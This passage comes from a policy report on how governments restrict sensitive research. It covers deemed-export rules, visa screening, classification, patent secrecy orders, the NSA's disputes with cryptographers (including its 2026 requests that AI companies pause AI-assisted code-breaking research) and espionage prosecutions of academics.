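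The exemption has limits. Entry 3E905 covers know-how for developing or making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design that manufacturers are adopting for their most advanced chips. Under section 742.6(a)(10), sharing this know-how with a newly arrived Chinese citizen requires a licence even inside the United States, so the lab has to check which kind of transistor the documents describe. An Iranian student would face restrictions on the older designs too, because separate anti-terrorism controls apply to them. If the Chinese student took the documents home to Beijing, she would be making an ordinary export, which the exemption does not cover.

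The sponsor's training code may be the most valuable thing in the lab and is probably the easiest to share. It is subject to the EAR because it is confidential, and letting the student read the source code counts as a release. But if it is ordinary code for training general-purpose models, no control list entry covers it, so it is EAR99 and she needs no licence. The lab should still check that she is not on a restricted-party list or working on behalf of an organisation that is. She could email the code to a friend in Beijing without an export licence, unless the friend were a restricted party or she knew of a prohibited military or weapons use. Doing so would break the sponsor's confidentiality terms and might be theft of a trade secret, so for now the code is protected mainly by contracts and trade secret law rather than export control.

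### The dispute over country of birth

The nationality test once nearly changed. In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that the deemed-export rule might not stop sensitive technology from reaching countries of concern. One weakness was that once a person acquired a new nationality, the old one no longer counted for licensing. An Iranian who had become a Canadian citizen could see technology that an Iranian citizen could not. The inspector general proposed that BIS use country of birth instead.

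The report also proposed changing "and" to "or" in the definition of "use", so that knowledge of how to operate a controlled machine could by itself require a licence. Universities may have feared this more than the birthplace test. They would have had to work out which of the thousands of instruments in their laboratories were on the control list, and which of their foreign students used them.

BIS asked for public comment on both ideas in March 2005 and received more than 300 responses, most of them hostile. Universities and companies objected that birthplace is a poor guide to loyalty, particularly for someone who emigrated as a child, and that collecting it would be intrusive and expensive. BIS withdrew the proposals in May 2006, keeping the existing nationality test and the word "and".

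It also set up an advisory committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee reported that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. The committee wanted tighter protection for a much shorter list of technologies, for which officials would weigh a person's whole background, including birthplace, past residence and present activities. BIS did not adopt this broader test. The committee was probably right that a person's latest passport is a crude guide to where their knowledge will end up. But a full background check takes far longer than reading a passport, and would have been practical only if the list had become as short as the committee wanted.

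### How many licences, and how long they take

Deemed-export licences have been rare compared with the number of foreigners in American research. BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gives 1,016 deemed-export cases processed that year and 1,026 the year before, when the country had more than half a million foreign students. BIS has also compiled separate deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022. Its main annual report for 2025 gives only totals for all exports, so it does not show how many deemed-export applications the government approved or refused.

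The totals give a rough idea of the wait. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days. That is within the 90-day legal benchmark but more than half of a university semester. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Exporters who answered CSIS's survey reported much longer waits, although many of them dealt in semiconductors, which attract closer review. Much of the delay comes from consultation. BIS can refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond, and disagreements go to an interagency committee.

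In fiscal 2022, license applications involving China took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications, as Shepardson reported for Reuters from a Commerce official's written testimony. The government approved 69.9% of the China applications and either refused the rest or returned them without action. A returned application is not necessarily a refusal, since BIS also returns applications that are incomplete or unnecessary. These figures include applications to ship goods to Chinese companies, which may fare better or worse than a request to let one student read a document.

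The number of licences also understates the burden of these rules. A university has to classify technology and check nationalities even when it turns out to need no licence. A professor may also leave a foreign student off a project to avoid the paperwork, and nobody counts those decisions.

### How much American AI research depends on people from abroad

A broader rule would reach a large part of the AI workforce. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China, covers researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the researchers in the top fifth of its 2022 data who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone took a first degree is only a proxy for where they were born, and the data underrepresent engineers who build training systems, because they publish less. But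 the figures leave little doubt that American AI depends heavily on immigrants.

The United States also depends on foreign AI graduates staying. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2019 that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities came from abroad, and that most of those who finished doctorates remained in the country. When such a graduate stays, the United States keeps both the knowledge and the person who can extend it. Because the rule does not cover permanent residents, a licence requirement for general training know-how would fall hardest on new arrivals, who are still deciding where to build a career. The requirement would also do nothing about permanent residents or American citizens who chose to pass on what they knew.

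### Britain's check at the visa stage

Britain screens some foreign students and researchers before their research begins. The Foreign Office runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which started in 2007 and covers postgraduate students and, since 2021, visiting and employed researchers in certain sensitive subjects. Applicants describe their background and proposed research, and they cannot get the relevant visa without a certificate. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. Screening originally covered links to weapons of mass destruction, and the government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020.

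The two systems have different weaknesses. An American university has to identify the technology, which is difficult when a project changes every month, and the rule has no effect if the technology is not on the list. British officials can refuse someone who plans to work on a sensitive AI project even if no export entry covers the methods. But they have to rely on an application written before the work starts to predict what the person will learn and do with it. Once the student is in the lab, the certificate does little to control what colleagues tell her, although she needs a new one if her research changes substantially.

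The British scheme has also become much stricter. The Guardian reported in March 2023 that the Foreign Office had rejected 1,104 applicants in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The scheme's wider scope must explain part of the increase. Outsiders cannot judge how accurate the screening is, because the number of refusals does not show how many of those people would have passed on anything harmful, and the government seldom gives applicants detailed reasons.

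In the United States, an employer that sponsors a foreign worker for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, must state on the petition whether it needs a deemed-export licence for that person. A university makes no such statement when it admits a doctoral student on an ordinary student visa, so it may not consider the question until the student is in the lab.

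## Government review and secrecy before publication

Deemed-export rules and visa checks limit who may learn something inside a laboratory, but they do not stop a researcher from publishing it. To prevent publication, the US government can classify the results, treat them as atomic secrets, put a secrecy order on a patent application or, in some circumstances, require an export licence for a paper. It can also ask researchers to hold back. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked three AI companies to pause a line of research on encryption.

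### Classification and atomic secrets

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. A company that makes a dangerous discovery with its own money and staff therefore has no general duty to submit it for classification. NSDD-189 does not change this, because it covers only federally funded research.

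Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". On the government's reading, this applies even to information that private individuals produce on their own. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

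In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had worked out the bomb's central idea after months of reading encyclopaedias and unclassified reports, touring weapons plants and interviewing people. He wrote it up for The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear arms. When a draft reached the Department of Energy, officials said that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

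American courts are very reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted an injunction in March 1979 to stop The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

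The injunction lasted about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons, gave his own account in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day. The Progressive published Morland's article that November, and no appeals court ruled on whether the government can own a secret that a private citizen worked out alone. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which readers could not otherwise have known.

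Atomic secrecy probably worked as well as it did because few people outside government had any reason to design a warhead. Most other sensitive fields, including cryptography and AI, have large civilian industries and thousands of researchers, so a "born secret" rule would make ordinary work a crime.

### Patent secrecy orders and their cost

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for making the invention public. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government refuse to publish an invention. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors who break an order can lose their right to a patent and go to prison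 for up to two years. Inventors under an order can claim compensation, but they have to prove their losses.

About 6,000 patent secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. Most covered government-funded inventions, but some bound private inventors who had never taken public money. Because the orders bind only people who apply for patents, they don't cover training methods that an AI company keeps as trade secrets.

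The best evidence on the harm done by such orders comes from an earlier and much larger programme during the Second World War. The Patent Office issued roughly 11,000 secrecy orders, most heavily in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted most of them together when the war ended. This allowed the economist Daniel Gross, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), to compare the affected inventions and companies with similar ones that were not affected.

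He found that the programme seems to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. But companies whose inventions had come under secrecy moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the orders ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and led to fewer later inventions that built on them. The size of these effects may not carry over to peacetime, since many of the companies were working on military contracts and would have changed direction after 1945 anyway. But companies seem likely to avoid fields where the government might seize control of their results in peacetime too, and promising researchers today can also avoid them.

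### An export licence for a flu paper

Export law can also apply to a manuscript, and the most famous example is European. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work, though it had no power to require this. In March 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication and the scientists had revised their papers, the board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's.

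The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, whose offices are in Washington. It cited the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers technology for listed pathogens. Fouchier first said he would send the paper without a licence, which could have meant prison. In April he applied under protest. The government granted the licence that month, and the paper appeared in June.

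His employer, Erasmus, went to court over the principle, relying on the European exemption for basic scientific research. In 2013 a Dutch district court held that the exemption did not apply because the work had a practical aim, and that the licence had been necessary. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside because Erasmus had received its licence and had nothing left to gain from the case, so the question remains open.

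The licence delayed the paper by only a few weeks and led to no cuts. But the government could have refused it, and the virologists learned of the requirement only after they had finished the experiments, written them up and discussed them at conferences. An American scientist in the same position would probably not have needed a licence, because of the EAR's allowance for manuscripts.

### The NSA and the professors

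Academic cryptography is the closest precedent for the disputes over AI, because the government has tried nearly every tool it has for restricting research on it. Until the mid-1970s the NSA had a near monopoly on the subject in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, known as RSA. The NSA worried that foreign governments might use this work to adopt codes the agency could not break, or to find weaknesses in American ones.

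In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, without saying where he worked. He warned that publishing or presenting papers on cryptography might break the ITAR, the arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT paused the mailing of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. At a conference that October, Hellman read out papers by two of his students while they stood silently beside him. Stanford's lawyers had advised this because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the ITAR to license the ideas of private cryptographers was unconstitutional, but the government left the rules as they were.

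In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who learned from the order that he could go to prison for discussing his own research. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle hoped to sell to radio and telephone users. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, the press covered the case, and the NSA dropped the order on Davida within about two months. It did not drop the order on Nicolai's group until October.

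Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, would have liked a law requiring review of some cryptography papers, but he concluded that he needed an arrangement scientists would accept. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of academics that also included the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would reply quickly and explain its objections as far as secrecy allowed. Authors who disagreed could go to an advisory committee, and they would remain free to publish regardless of its advice.

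Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that the NSA had produced no convincing evidence of harm from open research, that restraints would weaken the encryption that banks, businesses and ordinary people were starting to need, and that foreign researchers would continue their work regardless. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. The National Academies panel took much the same position on science in general the following year, when it recommended "security by accomplishment".

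### How voluntary review worked, and why it faded

The scheme was mild in practice. Accounts from the 1980s suggest that the NSA saw a couple of hundred papers and objected to fewer than ten, and that authors usually made the changes it requested. Some researchers reportedly mailed a paper to the agency on the same day they sent it to colleagues, so it was already circulating before the agency could review it. Supporters could argue that the scheme caused little harm, but it is harder to argue that it protected much, because the papers that worried the agency most may have come from people who never submitted them.

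Academics also had reason to doubt that review would stay voluntary. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation had told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his next project because the NSA wanted to fund it. He refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his results, and the foundation eventually paid. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested extending pre-publication review to other fields, such as computer hardware and software, but few scientists were willing to accept this.

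Other events made the review scheme irrelevant. Cryptography grew from a few university groups into an international field with its own conferences, and many of the best papers came from abroad. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir and two colleagues. The three were Israelis working in Israel and had already presented the work at conferences. The government withdrew the order once its absurdity became public, reportedly with the NSA's help. Two years later Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet, which the scheme could neither prevent nor penalize.

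The agency turned to products. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recounts that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned it. Independent researchers could find the flaw in a system designed by the country's best code-makers only because they were free to examine it.

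### Source code in court

The government still required licences to export encryption software, and it treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written and a paper explaining it. In 1992 the State Department told him that the cipher was a munition and he would need a licence. He sued in 1995.

He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations, and that a licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint on speech. Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in 1996. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her ruling by two votes to one, objecting especially that officials could refuse a licence without firm standards, a deadline or proper review by a judge. The government argued that code is also a working device, and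 that it wanted to control what the code did rather than the ideas it expressed.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but that he needed a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A district court sided with the government. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, although it said national security could still justify some regulation.

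These cases did not settle the matter, though people often cite them as if they had. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption code after notifying the government. Neither case then produced a final ruling against the licensing system. Industry had as much to do with the change as the courts did, since American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals with stronger encryption.

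### The discoveries of 2026

AI has made cryptography research sensitive again. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digitally signing messages to prove who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. An Anthropic model working with one researcher took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing to find a weakness that effectively halved its key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication. Nobody was using it yet, so publishing the attack put no one at risk.

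On 30 November Anthropic published several papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The papers were relevant to systems that people had begun to use, but Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards and that reviewers saw no danger to current data. Outside cryptographers could check this themselves because the papers were public.

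The companies handled another set of findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models they use internally, to stop people using them to develop new attacks on common encryption.

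Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal bodies had jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that a separate notice from the NSA alone called the same discoveries a significant threat. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but not imminent. People without access to the findings could not judge the danger for themselves, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

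### What the NSA asked for

Most of what is public about the government's role comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal office that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

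Reuters published more detail the same day in a story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two sources said that all three companies had paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. The New York Times had reported that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic released its lattice papers during its reported pause, so the request presumably did not cover publishing that earlier work.

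Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI models to look for weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires contractors on secret projects to hold clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

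It is unclear which law the NSA could use. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech & Security* (2026) also describes the agency's authority as unclear. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. The government can classify its own analysis of the findings, but a discovery that a company funded itself is not government information until the company agrees to treat it that way, for example by signing a contract. Export control may be the most useful tool. The Commerce Control List covers systems that defeat encryption and, in related entries, the technology behind them. Because the companies chose to keep their methods secret, they may have lost the fundamental research exclusion and may now need licences to share those methods with foreign colleagues.

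The NSA may not need a law to get its requests met. In 1981 it was asking favours of scattered professors who lost nothing by refusing, but in 2026 it is dealing with three companies that will think hard before refusing because they have a great deal of other business with the government. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Academics increasingly do this work with the companies' models, so limits on customers would restrict academic research too, without any official having to read a manuscript or defend an injunction in court.

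### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

The NSA has not explained the pauses publicly. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and notes that the companies police their own security. Stopping the research leaves less to steal. Another possible reason for the pauses is that replacing encryption across an economy takes years, and Castro cites the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. If they later learn how to break the encryption, they can read what they have stored, and no upgrade will protect messages sent before it. This seems to be the best reason for secrecy, and the critics say little about it.

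Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the government in a podcast, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying officials were right to decide who sees what, and when. His support carries some weight because the restrictions would apply to OpenAI, though they would apply equally to its American rivals.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. A Reuters source noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Those estimates are of general ability, and a rival with an equally good model might still take much longer to find a particular weakness, or might never look in the right place.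 But even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027, and most organisations will be slower. If the 90-day figure is roughly right, the weaknesses will stop being secret before the vulnerable encryption has been replaced.

The pause also does harm that withholding results does not. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and the post-quantum standards now being adopted are fairly new. The HAWK attack removed a bad candidate before anyone relied on it. If the companies best able to test the remaining ones stop trying, defenders lose those tests. Goldwasser (2026), one of the field's leading theorists, makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement for the view that slowing legitimate research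 won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, although both companies are reportedly complying with such a slowdown.

A clearance rule would also cause problems for the companies' many foreign experts. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Davida, by contrast, lived in the United States, which issued the secrecy order against him.

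Critics distrust the NSA in particular because it both protects encryption and breaks it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that nobody can be sure whether "the sword or the shield" is making the agency's decisions. The suspicion has a basis. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a US standard for generating the random numbers used in cryptographic keys, which the standards agency withdrew after documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the scheme in 2013. If the NSA saw every new weakness first, it could warn defenders or quietly use the weakness abroad, and outsiders could not tell which it had done.

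### When disclosure helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Their approach is better than treating the publication of dangerous knowledge as always wise or always reckless, as both sides in these disputes tend to do. They argue that publication helps attackers to the extent that attackers can understand and apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders to the extent that it brings more people to work on a solution, that an effective solution exists, and that the solution can spread easily.

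Software flaws usually do well on this test because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user within days. Computer security therefore has a strong custom of disclosing flaws, normally after a short delay for repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply borrowing that custom, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, for instance with convincing fake text, and these can't be patched the way software can.

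The case for publishing the hydrogen bomb design is weak because there is no defence for it to improve, although few attackers could use the knowledge, since a bomb needs rare materials and a large industry. The flu papers fall somewhere in between. They may have helped health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but vaccines take months to make and distribute, and a skilled laboratory could use the findings with far fewer resources than a weapons programme needs. The case for publication is strong for HAWK because the solution was not to adopt it.

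The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are the difficult case. The post-quantum standards offer a solution, but adopting them is slow and expensive. An attacker with the right expertise could learn a mathematical method quickly, so the companies were probably right to withhold the methods for now.

Even if researchers and the government are right to keep the details of an attack secret, they may not be right to withhold the names of the affected algorithms. Defenders need the names to decide what to replace first, but they don't need to know how the attack works. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the US standards agency has named no algorithms and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He fears a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems down. The counterargument is that attackers would know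 where to look if the algorithms were named.

But much of that hint is already public. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance that told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods on the list and published a guess at which were affected. A foreign intelligence service can surely do the same, but a hospital's IT department probably cannot, so the present arrangement may hide more from ordinary defenders than from the attackers who matter most.

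Neither the companies nor the NSA has announced a date for releasing the methods or restarting the research. By contrast, a patent secrecy order lapses after a year unless an agency asks to renew it, and someone who finds a software flaw commonly gives the maker about 90 days before publishing.

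## What espionage and export prosecutions show

Each control described so far depends on an assumption about how knowledge gets out of a laboratory. Court records are the best public evidence on this, because prosecutors have to state what a defendant took or shared, and the defence can dispute it. The US government has prosecuted many academics over ties to China but accused few of them of theft. The cases against employees of AI companies are mostly about copied files.

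### Roth and the drone project

John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison largely for sharing research with his students. He was an expert on plasmas (electrically charged gases), and a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had brought him into a US Air Force project to steer drones by running plasma across their wings. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, use the project's technical data. In 2006 he also carried project data to China on a lecture trip, and received another document there through a Chinese professor's email account.

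The university's export control officer had warned Roth that the work was restricted. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and breaking the law on arms exports, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth argued that he had not known the rules covered work at such an early stage, but an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the data helped the Chinese military, and it is unclear whether the data did.

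Export control was the right tool here, and it was already in place. The Air Force contract restricted the data, so the fundamental research exclusion did not apply and the students needed licences. But the university had no good way to enforce its officer's warning. It could have prevented most of the sharing by storing the data on a system that only approved people could access.

### Liu and the invisibility cloak

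Ruopeng Liu probably moved more valuable knowledge to China than Roth did, but nobody charged him. He was a doctoral student at Duke University from 2006 to 2009 in the laboratory of David Smith, a leading researcher on metamaterials. Metamaterials are engineered structures that can bend radio waves in ways natural materials cannot. Smith's group had become famous for a device that partly hid an object from microwaves, and the Pentagon paid for much of the group's research.

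Daniel Golden recounts in *Spy Schools* (2017) that Liu arranged for former colleagues from a university in Nanjing to visit the lab. The visitors photographed the equipment and later built a copy in China. Liu also encouraged Smith to collaborate with the Chinese group, and passed on ideas and data from other members of the lab. After graduating, Liu returned to China and founded Kuang-Chi, a technology group in Shenzhen whose products include metamaterials for the Chinese military. The FBI investigated but brought no case. Liu denies wrongdoing and says the work was fundamental research that anyone could read about.

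He may well be right legally. The research was unclassified and the group intended to publish it, and the exclusion protects such research. The Corson panel had proposed contract terms that would have let the Pentagon bar Chinese nationals from the project, but the 1985 directive left them out. More simply, Smith himself could have forbidden visitors to photograph the equipment.

### Three cases that collapsed

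In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chairman of Temple University's physics department, at his home. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, alleging that he had emailed Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making thin superconducting films. The device belonged to an American company, and Xi had agreed not to share it. But the emails concerned a different device, as one of the pocket heater's inventors confirmed in a sworn statement, and the government dropped the case that September. Xi had not shared anything that a security control should have stopped, and an independent physicist could have told the prosecutors so before the arrest. In 2016, the Justice Department began requiring its national security lawyers in Washington to oversee such cases.

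The FBI watched Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years because agents suspected him of spying, but they found no evidence of it. In February 2020 prosecutors instead charged him with wire fraud and false statements, alleging that he had hidden a part-time post at a Beijing university to get NASA grants. By law, NASA may not fund joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all charges in an order quoted in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The university later gave him his job back.

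In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and filing a false tax return. They said he had concealed Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, which funded his research. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, though MIT said the money had gone to the institute under an agreement MIT had signed. The government dropped the charges a year later, after learning from Energy Department officials that the form Chen completed had not required him to list the affiliations.

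Prosecutors did not accuse Hu or Chen of passing on anything secret, so export control and classification were irrelevant to both cases. Clear instructions on what to disclose might have prevented both.

### Tao and Lieber

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had accepted a post at Fuzhou University in China without telling his employer. In 2019 prosecutors charged him with defrauding Kansas and two federal agencies that funded his research. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and a false statement in April 2022, but the judge threw out the fraud convictions because Tao had done the research the agencies paid for and they had lost nothing. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction by two votes to one, holding that leaving the Fuzhou post off a university form could not have affected any funding decision.

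Charles Lieber is the clearest example of an academic who lied. Then head of Harvard's chemistry department, he had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month, plus more than $1.5 million for a laboratory there. The contract came through the Thousand Talents programme, which China uses to recruit scientists working abroad. Lieber denied his involvement in the programme to Defense Department investigators, misled Harvard about it, and left income from Wuhan off his tax returns. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts of false statements and tax offences. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement, and paid a $50,000 fine. In 2025 he took a post at a graduate school in Shenzhen run by Tsinghua University.

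Prosecutors did not allege that either man had stolen research. Honest disclosure would have let Harvard and the funding agencies decide whether Lieber's contract was acceptable, but it would not have controlled what he taught in Wuhan or prevented him from later moving to China with what he knew.

### The China Initiative's record

Most of these cases belonged to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that Attorney General Jeff Sessions started in November 2018. Xi's case came earlier. The programme mainly targeted economic espionage, hacking and trade secret theft, but Sessions also asked for a strategy against researchers China might be using to transfer technology.

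The department never defined a China Initiative case or published a full list of them, so the best counts come from journalists. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nineteen of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government. The magazine classed another 23 as research integrity cases, mostly about undisclosed ties. Nearly nine in ten of all the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of all the defendants.

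Bloomberg made a narrower count the same month, using 50 indictments that the department had posted on its website:

| Type of case | Share of the 50 indictments |
|---|---|
| Academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations | 38% |
| Economic espionage | 20% |
| Illegal exports or breaches of sanctions | About half the academic share |
| Hacking | A smaller share |

Prosecutors had dropped almost half of the academic cases by then. Most of the espionage cases were unresolved, and only three included an allegation that secrets had reached Chinese agents.

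The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them, and other cases were still open. Some convictions were for serious offences. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies, and he was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. Xu's group had used a university in Nanjing as cover for seeking company secrets. It invited a GE engineer to give a paid talk there, then pressed him for company documents. GE and the FBI worked together to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him.

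The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had led people to believe the department treated people of Chinese origin as suspects.

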